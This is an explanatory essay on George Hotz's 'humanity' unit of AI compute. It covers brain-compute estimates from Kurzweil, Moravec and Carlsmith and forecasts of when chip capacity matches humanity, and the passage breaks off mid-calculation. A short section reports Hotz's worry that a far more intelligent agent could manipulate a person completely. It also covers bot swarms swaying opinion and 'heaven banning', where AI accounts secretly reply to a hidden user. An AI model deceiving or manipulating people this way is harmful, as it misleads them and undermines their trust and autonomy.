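# Measuring AI output in "humanities" of intelligence, and what its volume and speed do to the information environment

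## The idea of "one humanity" of intelligence

People can measure how much artificial intelligence the world has by counting chips, the arithmetic those chips perform, or the words they produce. Some then convert the count into the number of people it would take to do the same thinking or write the same text. In 2023 the American programmer George Hotz introduced the largest of these units, the "humanity", which stands for the thinking capacity of everyone alive. Hotz became known at 17 for unlocking the original iPhone, according to USENIX, the computing association. He later founded comma.ai, which works on self-driving cars, and the tiny corp, which builds software and computers for running AI models.

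Hotz applied the unit to media in June 2023, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that generative models would produce a TikTok that people could not look away from. Fridman replied that TikTok was already close, although people still made the videos and the algorithm only recommended them. Hotz was concerned with how much intelligence went into the videos, which he said could be quantified. He put existing content at about one humanity's worth. "Once that generation is being done by a hundred humanities, you're done," he says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*. Fridman answered that the problem was speed as well as scale.

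The remark takes up a few seconds of an hours-long conversation, and Hotz gave no number, only the unit "exaflops". He had calculated an actual figure two months earlier.

### Persons, Tampas and humanities

Engineers rate a computer's speed in FLOP/s. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.1 by 0.27, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs each second. In April 2023 geohot, in *A Person of Compute*, a post on the blog Hotz keeps under that handle, set one person at 20 petaFLOP/s, which is 2×10^16 FLOP/s. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing capacity.)

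The larger units came from a price. Hotz reckoned that a person of compute cost about $250,000 on a tight budget, and that the most expensive thing anyone had built was the International Space Station, at $100 billion. The same money would buy 400,000 people of compute, roughly the population of Tampa, Florida, so he called that amount a Tampa. One humanity is 20,000 Tampas:

20,000 × 400,000 = 8 billion people

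8×10^9 people × 2×10^16 FLOP/s = 1.6×10^26 FLOP/s

A hundred humanities would be 1.6×10^28 FLOP/s.

Hotz defined the person of compute rather than deriving it. His post gives a hardware equivalent, 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which fill one rack and draw about 30 kilowatts, but no estimate of what neurons do. Hotz's slides, *the tiny corp*, list the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second, so 64 of them reach 19.97 petaFLOP/s. His figure for a human mind is therefore also the figure for a full rack of 2023 equipment. It could still be about right, but estimates that start from the brain itself vary by several orders of magnitude.

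When Fridman objected that people differ, Hotz said the person was "just a unit", like horsepower, which engineers use even though horses differ too. That is a fair defence of a rough number. But anyone can compare a horse with a steam engine by timing them as they lift the same weight, and nobody has an equally simple test for how much thinking a given number of operations per second amounts to.

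In January 2026, Hotz wrote about wanting a zettaflop of his own (10^21 FLOP/s). He equated the machine with "50,000 people working for you", which again gives each person 2×10^16 FLOP/s. He also called it "one million Claudes", after Anthropic's language model. A reader quotes the post in surprisetalk's *Will I ever own a zettaflop?* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News.

### Training, inference, copies and tokens

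A speed in FLOP/s is easy to confuse with a total in FLOP. Totals are mostly used to describe training, in which developers adjust a model's billions of numerical weights until it predicts its data well. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, wrote in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026) that today's large training runs use over 10^26 FLOP, up from about 10^14 for early systems. That total looks similar to Hotz's figure for one humanity, 1.6×10^26 FLOP/s, but Hotz's figure is a speed. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about six tenths of a second, whereas a data centre needs weeks or months.

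Hotz converts training totals into person-years. Meta trained its LLaMA model on 2,048 A100s, which he counts as 32 people, and the largest version took about three weeks, or roughly two person-years. He put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 100 person-years. Each person-year is a full year of nonstop computation, or 6.3×10^23 FLOP. Both figures hold only if every chip runs at its rated speed throughout, which chips in a working cluster seldom do. The GPT-4 figure is also less certain than the LLaMA one because OpenAI had not published the details behind it.

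Running a finished model to get output is called inference, and every post or video in a flood of content would require it. The developer pays for training once but for inference each time. In *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, a Latent Space interview from that year, Hotz guessed that cloud providers were doing only two or three times as much inference as training, and said they should be doing 10 to 100 times as much.

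Once a model has been trained, many copies of it can run at the same time, whereas each person has to learn a skill before using it. A surgeon cannot pass on twenty years of practice to a colleague in an afternoon, but a model's weights are a file that its owner can load onto every available machine. Hotz puts a million Claudes in a zettaflop, which is 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, so by his own figures one person of compute would run twenty copies.

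A single Nvidia H100, a newer chip than the A100, also runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 bits of memory). Data centres hold a mixture of chips, so analysts often state their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

| Unit | People | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Cost at Hotz's 2023 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2×10^16 | 20 | $250,000 |
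| Tampa | 400,000 | 8×10^21 | 8 million | $100 billion |
| Humanity | 8 billion | 1.6×10^26 | 160 billion | $2 quadrillion |
| Hundred humanities | 800 billion | 1.6×10^28 | 16 trillion | $200 quadrillion |

The prices are on the low side even for their time, since Latent Space put the 64 chips in a person at $640,000 to $1 million. Comparing machines at different numerical precisions can also mislead. The supercomputer El Capitan led the June 2025 Top500 ranking with 1.742×10^18 FLOP/s, according to the blog post *the singularity* (2025), and dividing by Hotz's unit gives 87 people. But the Top500 ranks machines on 64-bit arithmetic, which chips do more slowly than the 16-bit arithmetic used to define the person of compute, so El Capitan would count as more than 87 people if measured on 16-bit arithmetic.

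The output of language models is measured in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Some published counts cover all the tokens a model processes, including what it reads, and others cover only the tokens it generates. A machine can produce more words than a person while using much less compute. Hotz's tinybox, a $15,000 computer for the home, was to run at 738 trillion FLOP/s, a twenty-seventh of a person's compute. He wanted it to run the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA at five to ten tokens a second, which is 225 to 450 words a minute and faster than people ordinarily talk. The world could therefore have a humanity of machine-written words long before it has a humanity of compute.

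### The argument in three claims

Hotz's remark to Fridman compresses three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. An amount of compute can stand for an amount of human thinking.
2. Machines will supply many times the amount that humanity has.
3. People cannot withstand content with that much intelligence behind it.

Hotz himself qualified the conversion from compute to thinking. He told Fridman that some FLOPs do far more useful work than others, and a network with random weights does no useful work at all. He also thought little of the language models of 2023. The raps they wrote for him read like the ones in YouTube comments, and he blamed their training, which rewards a model for predicting typical text. Models have improved a lot since then, but the qualification still matters, because a hundred humanities of compute equal a hundred humanities of thinking only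 if the software uses its arithmetic about as well as a brain does.

The claim about supply is a forecast about chips, power and money, and Hotz's own post put a humanity of compute decades away. But his starting point of one humanity of intelligence behind TikTok's videos may be too high, because people spend most of their thinking on other things. Suppose that one hour in a hundred of human thought goes into making things for others to watch or read. One humanity of compute devoted entirely to content would then be a hundred times the human effort. If that ratio is what overwhelms people, the threshold comes much sooner than "a hundred humanities" suggests.

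That leaves the claim that people cannot withstand such content, and it has two quite different readings.

On one reading, a hundred humanities produce a hundred times as many items as one. Viewers have no more time to watch, so they see no more videos than before, and the extra ones matter mainly because a recommendation algorithm has more to choose from. How much that helps depends on how appeal varies from item to item. If appeal follows a bell curve, the most appealing of a million videos is about 4.9 standard deviations above the average and the most appealing of 100 million about 5.7, a modest gain for a hundredfold increase. If a few items are vastly more appealing than the rest, the gain is larger. Volume does a different kind of harm where someone, such as an editor or moderator, has to read everything that comes in.

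The other reading keeps the number of items the same and puts a hundred times as much thought into each. A hundred humanities divided among 8 billion viewers gives each viewer 100 persons of compute, running day and night. That is 2×10^18 FLOP/s per viewer, slightly above El Capitan's rating. A system with that much compute could write a hundred versions of a message and discard all but one, or study what made a particular viewer stop scrolling. Fridman's point about speed matters most here, because a system that revises its material within seconds of a viewer's reaction can learn from that reaction while the viewer is still watching. Hotz mentioned one scheme of this kind, "heaven banning", in which a platform hides a user's posts from other people and has AI accounts reply to the posts.

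Hotz seems to have meant the amount of thought behind each item. He spoke of the intelligence "behind" the content, but then said that an agent far more intelligent than a person could manipulate that person completely. This shifts the claim from how much thinking is done to how intelligent the thinker is. A hundred people working on an advertisement have more hours than one person, but they may not have a better idea. Readers of his 2026 post disagreed on this point in the surprisetalk thread. One commenter, mysecretaccount, doubted that a million Claudes would write a better novel than one Claude, since the underlying model sets the limit. Another, bitwize, replied that organising even a few copies into a team lets them take on much bigger problems. Neither was discussing persuasion, where the limit may lie in the audience, and only experiments on what changes people's minds can show how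 much extra thought helps.

### Who would be using it

Hotz told Fridman that the danger is "other humans using the machine", and that plenty of people are keen to manipulate others. He dismissed the idea of the machine turning on people by itself as B-movie science fiction. Fridman suggested that a thousand humanlike bots could build a narrative on Twitter and sway millions, and that a talented individual might do it better than a state. Hotz disagreed. He said he could find flaws in web browsers himself, but lacked the endurance of intelligence agencies to exploit them slowly and steadily over five years. It follows that cheap AI changes the most for people who want to manipulate others but could never before afford the staff.

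His remedy was to give the technology to everybody. A future in which only a small trusted group had powerful AI frightened him much more than one in which everyone had it, and he wanted a personal AI that would screen what reached him, like an ad blocker or a firewall for the mind. This softens "you're done" considerably, because the phrase fits a person who faces a hundred humanities with no machine of their own. An opponent with 100 persons of compute would still have about 2,700 times as much as the owner of one tinybox. But a filter has to examine only the few hundred items that reach its owner in a day, and spotting a manipulative message may take much less work than writing one. Hotz did not estimate how much work either takes.

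## How many FLOP/s match one human mind

Hotz's figure for a person, 2×10^16 FLOP/s, is the speed of a rack of 2023 hardware, but it is also an old estimate of the brain. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, published the same number 22 years earlier. Neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals, send electrical pulses to one another across junctions that biologists call synapses. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second at every connection:

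10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2×10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil also estimated humanity's total computing capacity before Hotz did. His essay's entry for the "Human Race" is ten billion brains, or 2×10^26 calculations a second. This is higher than Hotz's 1.6×10^26 only because Kurzweil assumed a larger population. He forecast that $1,000 of computing would match one human brain around 2023 and "all human brains on Earth" by 2050. In 2023 Hotz priced one brain's worth of computing at $250,000, which is 250 times Kurzweil's forecast.

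The 200 calculations a second is the weak input, because neurons on average fire far less often than that. Kurzweil later halved the total. The Singularity Is Near's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives 10^16 calculations a second for a program that does what each brain region does, and 10^19 for one that also simulates the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection, at a thousand calculations per signal. The book also predicts that the world will produce a humanity of new compute every year by the early 2030s. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out, this compares a year's output of hardware with the existing population of brains, though the difference is small if machines last only a few years.

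### Scaling up from the eye

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, avoided counting synapses. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does a job that engineers had already programmed into robots, so the cost of running the program indicates what the tissue is worth. In Moravec's *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998) the optic nerve has a million fibres, each reporting edges or motion in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such report:

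10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up an estimate of 10^9 instructions per second for the retina gives 10^14 for the whole brain. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

One of these is what the retina does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), notes that the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells use about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a single retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, though they may use much more arithmetic than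 the job needs.

The other uncertainty is how to scale from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec scaled by size, but *Robot Predictions Evolution* recounts an earlier attempt that scaled by number of neurons and came to only 10^13. Carlsmith found that the brain is equivalent to between 10^3 and 10^6 retinas, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. With that range, Moravec's estimate for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and the neural network estimates give 10^16 to 10^20. These results span eight orders of magnitude even though they all start from one well-studied piece of tissue, and the rest of the brain may not work like a retina.

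### How much of the biology to include

Copying a brain, rather than just matching what it can do, requires deciding which details to copy. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed at each level of detail. They multiplied the number of things to track by the operations each one needs per update and the number of updates per second.

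| What the program tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their pulses | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of small compartments within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Chemicals within each compartment | 10^6 | 10^25 |
| Proteins as well | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| Single molecules | 3×10^14 | 10^43 |

The figures are rough. The table lists 10^18 FLOP/s for individual neurons, but the inputs in that row (10^15 connections, ten operations per connection and 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10^19. The two researchers also polled attendees at a brain emulation workshop, and most thought the necessary level of detail lay between individual neurons and chemicals, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

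Seventeen years later, it was still unclear how much biological detail was needed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists several features whose importance remains poorly understood: gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), specific proteins, glial cells (the brain's main cell type besides neurons) and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once).

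The compute needed to track molecules doesn't matter for Hotz's argument, because a machine that floods people with videos and posts only has to produce outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can copy the writer's style and opinions but would probably invent an answer about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

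### Carlsmith's question

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain's outputs alone. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and looked for the number of FLOP/s that would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour.

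Saying that a given number of FLOP/s is enough to match a human mind is a weaker claim than saying it is equivalent to one. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, a builder might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough without knowing the minimum. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer.

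Joseph Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would match the human brain. The one he trusts most adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. The second compares brain regions with programs that do similar work. The third uses the brain's energy use and the laws of physics to limit how much it could compute, and the fourth is based on how fast the brain moves information.

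### The synapse calculation

The estimate from mechanisms begins with a multiplication like Kurzweil's, but with different inputs.

1. **Synapses.** A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in all.
2. **Firing rate.** An average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. Multiplying by the number of synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals arriving at synapses every second.
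3. **Operations per signal.** Each signal takes one FLOP, so the total is 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

This estimate uses a lower firing rate than many older ones, which assumed 10 or even 100 firings a second. Neurons can exceed 100 in bursts, but recording methods tend to pick out the busiest cells, and firing uses energy, which limits the average rate. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 study by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who used the energy available to estimate an average of 0.16 firings a second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If each of Kurzweil's 10^14 connections carried one signal a second, the total would be 10^14 a second, a two-hundredth of his published figure.

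The single FLOP in the third step assumes a simple model of a synapse. A pulse either arrives or doesn't, and if it does, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. A computer can represent this as one addition. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since most estimates put the information in a synapse's strength at a few bits.

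Real synapses are more complex, so he allows up to 100 operations per signal, which widens the range to 10^13 to 10^17. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who builds brain-inspired circuits, budgets 40 operations per signal to follow the synapse's response over the next 20 milliseconds, and reaches 6×10^16 for the brain.

Each neuron also has to combine its inputs, which determine whether it fires. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich of how much computation different models of this process need, leaving out the synapses and the neuron's branches. The simplest model takes 5 operations per millisecond of simulated time, or 5×10^14 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, take 1,200 operations per millisecond, or 1.2×10^17 FLOP/s for the same number of neurons. A simplified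 model that Izhikevich published in 2003 takes only 13 operations per millisecond, yet it reproduces 21 of the features he checked for, compared with 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley. So a model can omit much of the biological detail without changing how a neuron behaves, at least in isolation.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows exactly how the brain learns. Carlsmith thinks it probably fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow and so need fewer operations each second. He makes a similar argument about the brain's other signals, such as those from glial cells and diffusing chemicals. They may be important but tend to be slower, less precise or less common than the pulses between neurons.

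Carlsmith's range could still be too low. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a signal has arrived, needs 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second before counting the operations in each one. A deep neural network that researchers trained in 2020 to mimic a single neuron in detail could imply 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. Lower numbers are also plausible, because many neurons seem to duplicate one another's work, and evolution had to build the brain out of slow cells that fit inside a skull. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing, but he admits that it is easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary.

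Researchers have since repeated this calculation and got similar results when they used a realistic firing rate. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired chips, uses 0.7 firings a second and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which works out to 7×10^13 to 7×10^14 operations a second for the whole brain. The paper divides by the brain's 20 watts and reports the result as 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt.

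*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 8.6×10^16 to 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s. The difference is almost entirely due to the firing rate, because the paper assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the most that the brief recovery period after each pulse allows. At 0.7 firings a second, the same formula gives 6×10^13 to 6×10^14 FLOP/s, nearly the same as the estimate in *More than MACs*.

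*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s, with a range from 10^15 to 10^17. The low end counts only the signals that cross synapses, and it equals the top of Carlsmith's range for the same count. The estimate rises as Sharma adds the processing inside each neuron's branches and then the slower chemical signals.

This recent work doesn't make the inputs much more certain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the number of synapses per neuron in different areas of the human brain as surprisingly poorly understood, so the first step is still uncertain by a factor of ten. Agreement between the estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because they all assume that counting signals at synapses captures what matters, and an error in that assumption would affect them all.

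### Vision, energy and communication

To get an estimate that doesn't depend on counting synapses, Carlsmith compared the visual cortex, the region that processes what the eyes send, with a program that classifies images. The program uses 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He then supposed that the visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons and spends 1 per cent of its capacity on this kind of classification, and that matching human performance fully would take 100 times as much arithmetic:

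10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Other guesses for the same inputs give estimates from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. The inputs are, as Carlsmith says, "very made-up", but the estimate is still useful because only rather extreme guesses push it above 10^17 FLOP/s.

Landauer's principle gives something closer to an upper bound. It sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases at least one bit per operation, so a brain that computed this way could perform at most that many operations a second. The brain may not compute this way, though, and in theory a machine can carry out very long computations with very few erasures. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were nonetheless confident that the true requirement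 is well below this limit, mainly because nerve cells waste so much energy.

The communication method uses a supercomputer measure called traversed edges per second, the number of links in a network that a program can follow in a second. AI Impacts (2015) put the brain at 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 on this measure. Existing supercomputers have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each traversed edge per second, so a brain with the same ratio would have about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not checked whether brains and computers share this ratio. The method is also less independent than it looks, because it counts each signal crossing a synapse as one traversed edge and so repeats the synapse calculation with several hundred operations per signal instead of one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, compared communication in the brain with that in a single Nvidia V100 chip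 and found no advantage for the brain, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. These are personal judgements, and he stresses that he isn't a neuroscientist. He also suspected that the experts he reached leaned towards low numbers.

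There are good reasons to treat any such figure as tentative. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. By 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations, though Zanichelli and colleagues report models that now reproduce particular behaviours. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor from the 1970s. Although they could observe and alter every part of the chip, they found interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information.

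### One humanity at different figures per person

Hotz's estimate for one person is 20 times Carlsmith's central estimate, but still within Carlsmith's range. Multiplying by 8 billion to get the figure for one humanity leaves it uncertain by the same factor.

| FLOP/s per person | Where the figure comes from | One humanity (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Hotz's one humanity would equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
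| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 8×10^22 | 80 million | 2,000 humanities |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's "more likely than not enough" | 8×10^24 | 8 billion | 20 humanities |
| 2×10^16 | Hotz, and Kurzweil in 2001 | 1.6×10^26 | 160 billion | 1 humanity |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's range | 8×10^26 | 800 billion | a fifth of a humanity |

How much computing power "a hundred humanities" means depends on the FLOP/s assumed per person. At 10^15 FLOP/s per person, the hundred humanities that worried Hotz would take 8×10^26 FLOP/s, which is only five humanities by his own unit. They would take a twentieth of one humanity in that unit if each person equaled 10^13 FLOP/s.

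Kurzweil pointed out that if computing power grows exponentially, an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate shifts the forecast date for machines matching the brain by relatively few years. If computing power doubles every year, a factor of 20 shifts the date by a little over four years, and the full factor of 10,000 between the top and bottom of the table shifts it by about thirteen. But any estimate of how many people today's machines equal is uncertain by the full factor of 10,000.

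### Objections to the conversion

Carlsmith's estimate assumes that somebody has the right program. An actual program may need far more or far less arithmetic than the brain seems to, depending on how it works. A pocket calculator uses a tiny fraction of 10^15 FLOP/s and is better than anyone at long division. The LLaMA model that Hotz wanted to run at home has 65 billion weights, and each takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. At ten tokens a second, that is 1.3×10^12 FLOP/s, little more than a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure, but the model could not have done most people's jobs.

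The conversion estimates how much hardware would probably be enough to match a human mind, given the right program. It cannot predict what a given model can do or what running it will cost, and it was not meant to. For work that AI already does, one can measure the compute directly instead of estimating it from the brain. Finding the right program takes additional compute. One image classifier from the 2010s that Carlsmith cites needed 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

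A more practical complaint is that FLOP/s leaves out memory and the movement of data. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, thought megaflops were the wrong unit for a brain. *Brain limits* suggests counting synapse operations or measuring the total distance nerve impulses travel each second, because moving signals is a major limit on any computer. Izhikevich ran into the memory problem in 2005 when simulating 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses. Storing the connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program regenerated them whenever it needed them. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days on 27 processors. Zanichelli and colleagues now name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains, ahead of processing power.

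Hardware that matches the brain's computing speed can fall far short of its memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. He observed that computers had kept to roughly one byte of memory for every instruction per second, and that the brain seemed to fit the same pattern. An H100 has only 80 gigabytes for its 10^15 FLOP/s, less than a ten-thousandth of Moravec's ratio. By Carlsmith's estimate, one H100 is fast enough to match one person, but it would take 1,250 of them to store a person's synapses at one byte each.

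Two things weaken this point. A trained network may store the same abilities in far fewer bytes than a brain does. Machines can also share memory in a way people can't, since a data centre can load one set of weights and use it to answer many users at once. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) describes one model on one cluster of chips providing the conversation for a hundred virtual friends. Counting operations avoids the question of whether that makes one individual or a hundred, but Shiller adds that the count is hard to interpret and depends heavily on how much of the time the hardware is busy.

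Carlsmith assumes that memory and data links are adequate, so his figure covers only one of several requirements. An estimate based on FLOP/s alone will tend to overstate how many minds a set of chips could run, especially if each mind needs its own memories.

People also keep learning while they work, whereas a typical language model's weights stay fixed once training ends. The model can use new information only while that information remains in the text it is reading or in notes it can look up. In 1998, Moravec saw an advantage in this, because robots that run copies of software trained elsewhere can manage with modest processors. This reduces the computing power needed for skills that stay useful, but it helps less with a job that depends on knowing what a particular client said last spring.

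Many tasks also need a body, but Carlsmith counts only the brain's part in them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a body would take around 10^14 FLOP/s, and a convincing world around it several times that. They called the computation for the surroundings minuscule, which is true relative to the 10^18 FLOP/s or more that they expected the brain to need. If the brain needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, the body and its surroundings add roughly half of that.

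Multiplying one brain's FLOP/s by 8 billion then treats a humanity as 8 billion brains working separately. A person working alone, without tools, books or anyone to ask, produces very little of what they would in a hospital or a film studio. People specialise and correct one another's mistakes, and each generation starts from what earlier ones wrote down. Machines can also draw on much of that written record. But measuring a single brain's FLOP/s, however accurately, doesn't measure how much a group of brains would achieve.

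## How many human equivalents today's chips could run

Analysts convert computing capacity into human equivalents in four ways. They divide the total FLOP/s of the world's chips by the brain's FLOP/s, compare the tokens a company generates with the speed of human thought, measure how many tokens a model uses on a job that takes a person an hour, or work out how many copies of a model its training hardware could run. The answers can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same hardware.

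### Chips divided by brains

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, those chips come to:

15×10^6 × 10^15 = 1.5×10^22 FLOP/s

Computing power of 1.5×10^22 FLOP/s matches 15 million people, or about 0.2% of humanity, at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. At Hotz's estimate of 2×10^16, it matches 750,000 people, just under twice the population of Tampa.

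Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Buyers need time to install them, so perhaps 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts the combined capacity of the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres in July 2026 at about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of all deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, which is the newest figure but may be too high because the 60 include sites still under construction. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents, and if they kept growing at their recent rate, the total sold by mid-2026 would be closer to 31 million.

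Most of the institute's estimates could also be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves out smaller manufacturers and doesn't subtract retired chips. It also defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic. This hardly changes the number of H100-equivalents, because most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. But it does affect the comparison with people, because an H100 performs about 2×10^15 operations a second at 8 bits, the precision Carlsmith assumed. One could therefore reasonably double every count of people that uses the 16-bit speed.

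### When the chips would match one humanity

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. The table starts from 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and assumes that total capacity also grows 2.5-fold a year.

| FLOP/s per person | People matched in July 2026 | Share of humanity | One humanity arrives |
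|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4.4 billion | 55% | early 2027 |
| 10^15 | 44 million | 0.55% | 2032 |
| 2×10^16 (Hotz) | 2.2 million | 0.03% | 2035 |
| 10^17 | 440,000 | 0.006% | 2037 |

Starting from 31 million instead would delay each date by about five months. The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI has also published a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year for total capacity since 2022. At that rate, capacity would reach one of Hotz's humanities in 2033, while doubling each year would delay this to 2038. At 2.5-fold annual growth, it would reach a hundred of them in about 2040.

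Hotz's 2023 post allowed a longer wait of 24 years to go from one Tampa to one humanity. That 20,000-fold increase takes 14.3 doublings, which would take 29 years if each took two years. To fit into 24 years, the doublings would have to come every 20 months. They have come much faster since the post appeared, because companies have been buying more chips as well as better ones. The world passed one Tampa of AI chips, 8 million H100-equivalents, in early 2025. If the total doubled every nine months, it would reach one humanity less than 11 years later.

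Such growth would soon become extremely expensive. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If that buys about 30 million H100-equivalents, each costs some $33,000, including its share of the building and networking. Computing per dollar from AI chips has historically risen about 30% a year. At that rate, reaching 8 billion H100-equivalents in 2032 would cost about $36 trillion in the final year alone, around a third of what the world now produces. Reaching Hotz's humanity in 2035 would cost nearly $300 trillion in the final year.

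Electricity is a similar problem. The 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, not counting cooling and other overheads. Eight billion of them at the same efficiency would use a thousand times as much electricity as the city.

The dates after 2030 would therefore require AI to make the economy grow far faster than it does now. That could happen, and some forecasters expect it, but the chip trend alone is not evidence for it. If spending stayed flat and computing power per dollar grew 30% a year, a 20,000-fold increase would take 38 years. The early 2027 date doesn't depend on faster economic growth because it requires only 80 million H100-equivalents. It does assume that 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for a human mind, which is the low end of Carlsmith's range.

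### OpenAI's digital workers

In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI tried to make an estimate that didn't rely on comparisons with the brain. They estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million "human-equivalent digital workers" on tasks that AI could already perform, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

They began with the number of tokens that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, produced in a day. OpenAI had an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which about 44%, or 480,000, ran finished models for users. Chips doing this work reach only about 5% to 30% of their rated speed, so the researchers credited the 480,000 with around 10^25 FLOP a day. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size. They guessed that 50 to 300 billion of its weights take part in producing each token, and each weight needs about two operations, which makes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token:

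10^25 ÷ (10^11 to 6×10^11) ≈ 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day

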